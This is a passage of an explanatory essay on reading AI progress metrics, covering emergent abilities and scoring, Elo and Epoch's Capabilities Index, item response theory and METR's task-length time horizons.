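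Independence can also be tested without data on individual steps. Under the formula, the length of task that a system completes half the time should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the length it completes 80% of the time, whatever its error rate. Fogelson and colleagues give this ratio as 5 in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, or because systems notice and repair some of their mistakes. If mistakes led to more mistakes, the ratio would be pushed below 3.1. The independence assumption seems to fail in different ways on different tasks, so one can't safely convert step accuracy into task length without testing the assumption on the tasks in question.

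### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same multiplication of small errors was central to an earlier argument about sudden progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one example that Berti and colleagues cite, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If abilities really appear this way, dangerous ones might appear without warning.

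In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises in equal steps, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a correct answer accelerates, from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

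To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and marked the same answers in two ways. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model when only a perfect answer counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the tokens that needed correcting. They also found that small tests had created a false floor, because even the smallest models did better than chance when there were more test problems.

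Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases came from just two of its 39 preferred ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced jumps in the scores of image-recognition systems, which were not known for sudden abilities, by counting a set of images as correct only if the system classified every image in it correctly.

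Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not ruled out emergent abilities, and later work found some jumps that don't depend on the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then they improved. This pattern held even on measures that give partial credit.

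*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The researchers trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points, and the copies often split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of successful copies rose smoothly with model size. A chart with one copy per size may therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which copies the researchers happened to train.

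Berti and colleagues also object to the partial-credit marking that made the jumps disappear. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000, so it's odd to call it nearly correct. The objection is fair, though it doesn't restore the original claim. Partial credit is better for predicting how the next model will do, because it shows improvement before whole answers are right. If only a correct sum is useful, exact match measures usefulness better, and the jump in usefulness may be real.

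### Gaps that close on one measure and grow on another

A ceiling affects comparisons between developers as well as between years. Fogelson and colleagues asked whether AI developers with small, fixed budgets will catch up with rich ones whose spending keeps growing. Better chips and methods make the effective compute of both grow exponentially, but the rich developer's grows faster. After t years, the poor developer has a^t C₀ and the rich one has b^t C₀, where C₀ is their common starting point and b > a > 1. Let P(C) be a smooth measure of performance that never falls as compute rises.

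The paper's first theorem is that if P has an upper limit, the gap P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) goes to zero, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit. Any percentage score will therefore show the poorer developer catching up eventually, whatever skill it tests.

When a measure P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows extremely slowly. Provided that the slope of P against log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, eventually only rises or only falls, the gap goes to zero if and only if P(C)/log log C does. On a measure equal to log C, the gap is t log(b/a) and grows every year, while on one equal to log log C it settles at a constant, log(log b/log a). Going from 10²⁵ units of compute to 10⁵⁰ adds only 0.69 to log log C. Most of the measures without a ceiling that Fogelson and colleagues discuss, such as the length of task a system can complete, rise much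 faster than log log C.

They estimate that each year chips improve by a factor of about 1.36, methods improve by a factor of 2.8, and rich developers triple their spending. At these rates, the poor developer moves along the same path at about 55% of the rich one's speed. The table applies that figure to two developers who both start at 90% accuracy, assuming that the number of nines in each one's accuracy rises at a constant rate.

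| Rich developer's accuracy | Poor developer's accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 97.2% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 99.999% | 99.94% | 0.06 | 1.8 |

In points, the gap opens and then almost vanishes. In nines, it keeps growing.

The theorem doesn't predict when a gap will close. A gap on a bounded measure can widen for years before it closes, and it may never close if the poor developer stops benefiting from shared improvements. The theorem also doesn't cover contests in which the best system takes the whole prize, however small its lead.

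Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Since success can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and will keep gaining from better models. Fogelson and colleagues also consider tests for harmful behaviour that measure the share of cases in which a model misbehaves. If that share falls by 20% a year while the damage per case grows by 50%, expected harm rises by 20% a year even though the test results improve.

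## Reading Elo ratings and capability indexes

Estimating an underlying ability from many results is one way to avoid the floors and ceilings of percentage scores. Elo ratings have long done this for chess players, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does it for AI models. Neither measure has a maximum. Whether their units are equal, as they seem to be, depends on the formula that connects ability with results.

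### Elo and the odds of winning

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the gap between two ratings. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A's odds are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). If we define a player's strength as S = 10^(R/400), the odds are S_A/S_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Solving for R gives R = 400 log₁₀ S, so an Elo rating is the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength, scaled by constants. Ord explains that these constants keep the numbers close to those of an older chess rating system.

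Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would not change any of the predictions, so Elo is an interval scale. Strength has a natural zero, because a player with no strength would lose to everyone. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent.

Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, then gains 120 Elo points every two years. Its odds of winning double every two years, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, so they grow exponentially while its rating grows linearly. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%, which looks like a slowdown. Ord objects to papers that contrast other fields with chess, where AI has supposedly improved only linearly. Part of that contrast may come from rating chess players on a logarithmic scale.

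### Where winning stops matching skill

Both scales measure the odds of winning. This suits games, where being good mostly means winning, but even there the odds are an imperfect measure of skill. Suppose the better of two players wins 60% of single games, which corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points. She would win 65% of best-of-three matches, a lead of 106 points. Luck matters less over three games, so the same difference in skill produces a bigger gap in ratings. If a league switched to best-of-three matches and kept the old formula, its new players' ratings would be more spread out, and its progress would seem to speed up.

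Very strong play causes another problem, because the best chess programs almost never lose from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments start games from positions that favour one side instead. The results therefore measure how well the programs exploit or defend positions they would probably never have reached on their own. A program that never lost to a human champion would also have infinite odds of beating her, but few people would call it infinitely better at chess.

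Odds and skill differ more outside games. We could treat each question in a mathematics benchmark as an opponent that an AI model beats by answering correctly. A model that gets 80% right then has odds of 4 to 1, and a model that gets 50% right has even odds. The first model's odds are four times as high, but this doesn't make it four times as good at mathematics.

### How Epoch builds its index

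The ECI treats whole benchmarks in much the same way. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted a longer record of AI progress than any one benchmark could provide. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its discrimination, which Epoch calls its slope. The link function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

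Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

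Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, since none were known beforehand. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searched for the values that best predicted those scores. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so it doesn't assume that capability rises at any particular rate.

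Models that took different tests can be compared if other models connect the tests. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an old benchmark with a slope of 0.1. On the logistic curve, that is a difference of 1 in α(C − D), so B is 10 points ahead. On a newer benchmark they score 12% and 50%, a difference of 2 over the same 10 points, so its slope must be 0.2. A third model takes only the newer benchmark and scores 73%. That is a difference of 1 from B, which puts the third model 5 points ahead. If A and B hadn't taken both tests, we couldn't tell whether this lead was 5 points or 10.

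The fit doesn't determine where zero falls or how large a point is. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. In the original paper these models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so a gap of 0.84 became a gap of 20. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this rescaling can't turn acceleration into deceleration.

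Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The new version uses the same logistic formula, so the spacing between models still depends on the same assumption.

### The curve that sets the units

Solving the formula for capability shows how much the link function matters. If s is the score as a fraction, then

C − D = (1/α) ln(s/(1 − s))

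The logarithm appears only because σ is logistic, and a different curve would give different distances. Suppose successive models score 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% on one benchmark. The table gives the gains in capability if the link is the logistic curve, a straight line, or the lopsided S-curve exp(−exp(−x)), which rises quickly from 0% and approaches 100% more gradually.

| Rise in score | Straight line | Logistic curve | Lopsided curve |
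|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73.1% | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 73.1% to 88.1% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 88.1% to 95.3% | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The models rank in the same order on all three curves, but progress slows down on the straight line, is steady on the logistic curve, and speeds up on the lopsided one.

Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one may be in the middle of another. If the benchmarks have curves that differ only in position and steepness, a distance measured near the top of one can be checked against the same distance measured near the middle of another.

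The check fails if every benchmark can have its own curve. If f_b is the curve that turns capability into a score on benchmark b, then for any rescaling g we can replace each capability C with g(C) and each f_b with f_b(g⁻¹(·)), which undoes the rescaling. Every predicted score stays the same, so we can determine only the order of the models from the scores, not which version is right.

A shared curve would mean that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes as much extra capability as going from 88% to 95%. That seems doubtful for sets of tasks as different as visual puzzles and software repairs. The three imaginary benchmarks in the previous section would each have a different curve, because their designers concentrated the tasks at different levels.

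Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and they predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The choice of curve probably matters little for the overall pattern, because the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. It matters more for a change of slope, which depends on the distances between a few models at the frontier.

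### What one unit means

Item response theory offers several models that differ in how much they assume. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a person of ability X and a question of difficulty Y,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(Y − X))

Apart from the constants, this is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent. All questions have the same slope, or discrimination, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.72, on every question. The ECI uses a two-parameter model, which also gives each benchmark its own slope. Mokken scaling drops the logistic curve and assumes only that better test-takers are never less likely to answer a question correctly.

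| Model | What one more unit of ability does | Scale it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | Multiplies the odds by 2.72 on every question | Interval, for the logarithm of the odds |
| Two-parameter | Multiplies the odds by a factor that varies with the question | Interval, if the assumed curve is right |
| Mokken | Has no fixed effect, because there is no unit | Ordinal |

An ECI point therefore multiplies a model's odds by different amounts on different benchmarks, such as about 1.08 on WeirdML and about 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Epoch could build a Rasch version by using only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but it would have to discard much of its data. That version would still measure how well models answer the remaining questions, and that performance may not be proportional to the ability the questions are meant to test.

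A Rasch scale also has the problem Ord found in chess. If we replace each ability X with e^X and each difficulty Y with e^Y, the chance of a correct answer becomes e^X/(e^X + e^Y), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. This version fits the data equally well. But when X rises by equal steps, e^X accelerates. No pattern of right and wrong answers can show which of the two is the person's real ability.

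### Michell's objection

All such scales assume that an ability is a quantity, with equal units that a good enough test could find. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of mental traits, usually make the same assumption. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that it is a hypothesis and that they should test it before assigning numbers. In traditional IQ tests, for example, the designers rank the test-takers and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because the designers spaced the scores that way.

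One reply is that statistical models do test the hypothesis, because they make predictions that can fail. Under the Rasch model, if one person's odds of answering an easy question correctly are three times another's, the same ratio should hold on a hard question. If it doesn't, the model is wrong. The ECI also makes predictions, and on benchmarks with more than 25 scores it accounts for 71% of the variation on average.

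This answers the objection that nobody tests anything, but it doesn't justify the units. The straight line predicted scores as well as the logistic curve, although the two imply different distances. The Rasch model's distances also depend on people answering somewhat unpredictably, because they come from how often a weaker person gets a question right that a stronger person gets wrong. If everyone got every question up to their own level right and every harder one wrong, this would never happen, and the test would show only their order. It would be strange if ability stopped having equal units just because people answered more consistently.

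### Did the benchmarks bend the trend?

The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI. The change came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. But designers were also releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the benchmarks.

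Their discrimination provides some evidence for this. In the fit behind the index, benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without the penalty that keeps the fit's estimates from becoming extreme.

Higher discrimination doesn't distort the index if the fit estimates it correctly. In the example with models A, B and C, the newer benchmark was twice as steep, and the calculation gave C the right 5 points. But if the fit underestimates how much steeper new benchmarks are, it overstates the gains measured on them. If they are twice as steep and the fit estimates 1.5 times, those gains come out a third too large. As a rough guide, an error of that size would explain only part of a near-doubling in speed.

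The fit may also get the slopes of new benchmarks wrong because it has few useful scores to estimate them from. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They think they have probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are.

A second possible distortion comes from giving each model only one number. Suppose models gained 8 points a year in both knowledge and reasoning until 2024, and since then have gained 4 in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that weighted the two skills equally would rise by 9.5 points a year, a modest acceleration. But if most new benchmarks test reasoning, the index will rise by closer to 15 points a year. The reasoning models' lead will appear in the fit as higher general capability, and the new benchmarks may also get steeper estimated slopes because they separate these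 models clearly from the others. That would produce the pattern in the estimates.

Models are strong at different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. There is also no neutral way to weight the skills. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same.

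Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three of the four measures it compared. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination. We would expect that exception if changes in the benchmarks caused the speedup. Progress on a set of mathematics benchmarks also sped up, though apparently by less than on the ECI. The only benchmark in that set from before 2024 is 30% to 40% less discriminating than the others. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up too, but the measure combines easier and harder sets of tasks and may have a similar problem.

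The acceleration may still be real rather than an artefact. If reasoning models were a big advance, designers would have had good reason to write harder reasoning tests, and those tests would have separated the new models sharply from the old ones.

### The case for the index

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear. According to Epoch, a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This reasonably describes what the formula assumes, but the formula uses the logistic curve to define equal gains, and nobody has separately measured how impressive those gains are.

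Several checks in the Rosetta Stone paper support the index. In one, Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the model each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 of their units a year, close to the 0.55 in the full data, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the overall rate doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But random removal leaves the newer benchmarks just as concentrated in reasoning, so it can't show whether that concentration caused the bend.

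They also tested whether developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which developers had published scores than on others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This eases the concern about deliberate tuning, but the test doesn't compare new benchmarks with old ones, because both groups contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later.

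Models that don't reason before answering provide a better argument against a simple stretching of the scale. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have risen by only 6. Before the bend, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year. If the newer benchmarks had inflated every model's gains, non-reasoning models should seem to have sped up too, but they haven't. Developers may have put less effort into those models, which could hide some inflation, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with a stretch that affected all models equally.

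The figures aren't evidence against the second distortion, because an index that had shifted towards reasoning would show the same split between the two kinds of model. Epoch warns in its study of the four measures that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

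A simulation could show whether the benchmarks could produce such a large bend. Ho and colleagues have already run their method on artificial data in which capability rose steadily, and on average it reported an acceleration 38% of the time. Each simulated model had a single capability. One could instead give each model two skills that improve steadily, shift the newer benchmarks towards one skill and make those benchmarks 1.5 to 2 times as steep. If Epoch's method still found almost no bend, the benchmarks would be an unlikely cause. If it often found a near-doubling, the bend in the real data would be weak evidence of faster progress.

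New test results would be more informative still. Researchers could give models from 2022 to 2026 the same large set of questions, ranging from very easy to very hard within each subject. The set would need to cover knowledge, language and vision as well as reasoning, in the same proportions at every level of difficulty. The questions would also need similar discrimination, so that one part of the scale wasn't stretched more than another. If the bend remained under several plausible link functions, changes in the benchmarks could no longer explain it. If it appeared only in mathematics and coding, those skills would have accelerated, and whether AI capability as a whole had too would depend on the weight given to them.

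## Reading task-length measures

Epoch AI's index gets its units from an assumed curve. METR instead uses a unit from outside AI, the time people need to complete the same tasks. It reports each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time. A horizon of two hours seems to need no further interpretation because hours are a familiar unit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

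Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person seconds. One bug fix takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

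The researchers first timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, not two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

The AI systems then attempt each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

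p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, σ the logistic curve that Epoch also uses, and h and β two numbers estimated from the system's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is simpler in odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

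A system with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested. The last step is to plot each system's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line, so horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

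A system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a two-hour task therefore needs to know what kind of task it is as well as its length.

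### A ratio scale of what?

Human time is a ratio scale, so ratios between horizons are meaningful, but only as comparisons of how long tasks in METR's collection take people. The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI system can work alone, or how long the system needs to do the tasks, which is usually much shorter. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds with GPT-5's of about three hours and concludes that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder". The quotation marks are appropriate because the measurements only show that the tasks take people 5,400 times longer.

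*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum essay, disputes that time can stand in for difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Comparing difficulty by time is safer for METR's tasks, which are far more alike, but it can fail completely outside that range. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits METR with finding a common scale for very different tasks, but notes that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AI, and that some jobs that take people an extremely long time are quick for AI.

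Task lengths also depend on whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If every task length were overstated tenfold, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. An error that varied with task length, however, would change it. On another set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep.

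METR's own long tasks may have a similar problem. METR (2026) concedes that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If the estimates of their length are systematically too high or too low, the measured acceleration in 2025 is also wrong.

The domain affects the horizon even more than the choice of people does. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, where AI systems often misread the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A horizon is therefore incomplete without a named set of tasks.

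### Where the exponential might come from

Even if METR's times are exactly right, the exponential may tell us more about people than about AI. Suppose the time a person needs for a task is

t = e^(k(D − A))

where D is the task's difficulty, A the person's ability and k a constant. Each step up in difficulty then multiplies the time instead of adding to it. A puzzle solver might need 1 minute at level one, 4 at level two, 16 at level three and 64 at level four. An AI system that climbed one level a year would have a time horizon of 1, 4, 16 and then 64 minutes. Its horizon would grow exponentially even though it made the same progress every year.

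Some evidence supports this picture. Psychologists who study how long people take over test questions often use a formula of this kind, in which a more able person is faster by a constant factor. Times also vary by factors in METR's data, where different people's times for the same task scatter roughly evenly around the average on a logarithmic scale. The plain percentage of METR's tasks that a system solves has risen by about 6 points for each doubling of its horizon. Measured by that percentage, progress looks like two straight lines, with the second steeper than the first.

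None of this proves that ability is the logarithm of the horizon. The formula requires a difficulty scale with equal steps, and the times people take on tasks can't establish one, because we could space the levels differently and change the formula to match. As with any percentage score, the units of this one depend on the mix of tasks, here how many of each length METR included.

Still, treating the horizon itself as capability has strange consequences. METR's figures put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the successor would have added 426 units, more than the 293 that all earlier AI research had produced. Most people would find that hard to believe of an update that arrived within months. On the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% as large as everything before it, and both figures for Opus 4.6 are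 very uncertain, but earlier updates give similar results. Any measure that keeps doubling has this property, since each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. This doesn't refute the linear reading, but anyone who adopts it has to accept that a single update can add about as much capability as all the research before it.

The best argument for measuring tasks in time is that people are paid for their time. A client who hires a programmer for eight hours pays about eight times as much as for one hour. If we care about the human labour that AI could replace, time is a natural unit, and doubling the horizon doubles something valuable.

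But the horizon is the length of one task, and the labour an AI system saves also depends on how many such tasks there are and how much help it needs. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Some work is also worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The link between price and success is uncertain too, since OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, didn't predict whether a model could do it.

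### From human time to difficulty for AI

METR's curve contains a further assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The AI systems' own results can test this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In place of the logarithm of human time they put an adjustable function f:

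log odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, and β is a slope that all systems share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can rise quickly or slowly but never fall. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version in which each task's difficulty varies around the value given by f, and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together.

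The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was little harder for AI systems than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

A flat stretch, where longer tasks require little extra ability, can make steady progress look like a burst of speed. Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months and each doubling of task length normally requires one unit. Going from 2 to 30 minutes would then take almost two years. If each doubling in that range required only a tenth of a unit, it would take just over two months. The horizon would grow ten times faster across that range and then return to its old pace, even though ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

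A flexible curve can always fit the data it was fitted to at least as closely as a straight line can, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had held back. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted each group once. Because each family stayed in a single group, the curves couldn't succeed merely by having been fitted to a similar task. They graded the predictions in four ways, two of which concentrate on the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both versions of the new model beat the straight line on all twelve combinations of grading and weighting.

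The new curve's advantage over the old one came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest systems the two curves almost coincide, and for most individual systems we can't tell from the data which curve is better. The flat stretch is therefore good evidence about how to read the middle of METR's chart, but weak evidence about how to read the top.

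Nguyen and Fithian then compared their ability estimates with METR's published horizons. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's logarithmic axis, the two sets of points were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the corrected ones. A straight line through the whole range had averaged out the flat stretch. METR's chart therefore seems to work well as a chart of ability in log-odds, but its labels in minutes are misleading in the middle of the range.

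On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart shows ability rising at a constant rate, and the exponential appears only when ability is converted to minutes. This supports the idea that the exponential comes from the human times, but it doesn't settle the matter because, as with the Rasch scale, one could replace every ability by its exponential and fit the same results equally well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

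### The seam between short and long tasks

METR's collection combines separate sets of tasks. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds. HCAST starts at about a minute and supplies most of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST instead of falling smoothly.

The two sets may also differ in discrimination, because a small gain in step accuracy raises the success rate much more on a task with many steps than on a single-step task. Steady progress would then raise scores slowly while systems were working through the short tasks and faster once they reached the long ones. The overall score does start rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks end.

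Results on short tasks can substantially change the estimated horizon of even a very strong system. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% later. Without them, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply. One would expect this if a single slope were fitted to two sets of tasks with different discriminations, though occasional careless mistakes would have the same effect.

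If the seam at one minute caused the apparent acceleration of 2024, the time horizon and Epoch's index wouldn't be independent evidence of it, because both would have switched to more discriminating tests at about the time that reasoning models arrived. But the dates don't fit perfectly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023, so the leading systems had crossed the one-minute boundary well before 2024. The seam could still have an effect after that, because the curve uses results on tasks of every length.

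Kwa and colleagues also estimated the 2023 to 2025 trend without the short tasks. It was about 20% faster than the 2019 to 2025 trend on the full collection, and they judged the two consistent. A better test of whether the bend comes from combining short and longer tasks would be to use only tasks longer than a minute, include the models released since, and check whether the bend remains.

### Do doublings get easier?

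Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. One argument is that an AI system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. A more intuitive argument is that someone who can manage a six-month project already has most of the skills for a year-long one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new skills.

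The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds this possibility into its model of when AI will reach various milestones. A small change in the assumption makes a large difference. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, then n doublings take T(1 − q^n)/(1 − q) months, and infinitely many take T/(1 − q). The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling that takes six months.

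| Each doubling's length compared with the last | Months to 192 hours (4 doublings) | Months to about 200,000 hours (14 doublings) | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 24 | 84 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 22 | 61 | 120 |
| 10% shorter | 21 | 46 | 60 |
| 20% shorter | 18 | 29 | 30 |

After four doublings, when the system can do tasks that take a little over a working month, the first three rows differ by only about three months. A factor-of-two error in one horizon, which is normal for METR's estimates, shifts the date by about six months. The rows separate clearly only at lengths where nobody has tasks. METR's criticism of the AI Futures model is that the argument for faster-than-exponential growth is good, but there is little data on how much faster the growth is, and this one setting can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

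For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the growth in task length much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. These data can't rule out hyperbolic growth, and the trend could have changed since then. The measured trend could also change because of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay straight beyond the present range. Over another stretch where difficulty rises little with human time, task length would double faster without any speed-up in ability. A stretch where difficulty rises steeply would slow the doublings even if ability kept improving at the same rate.

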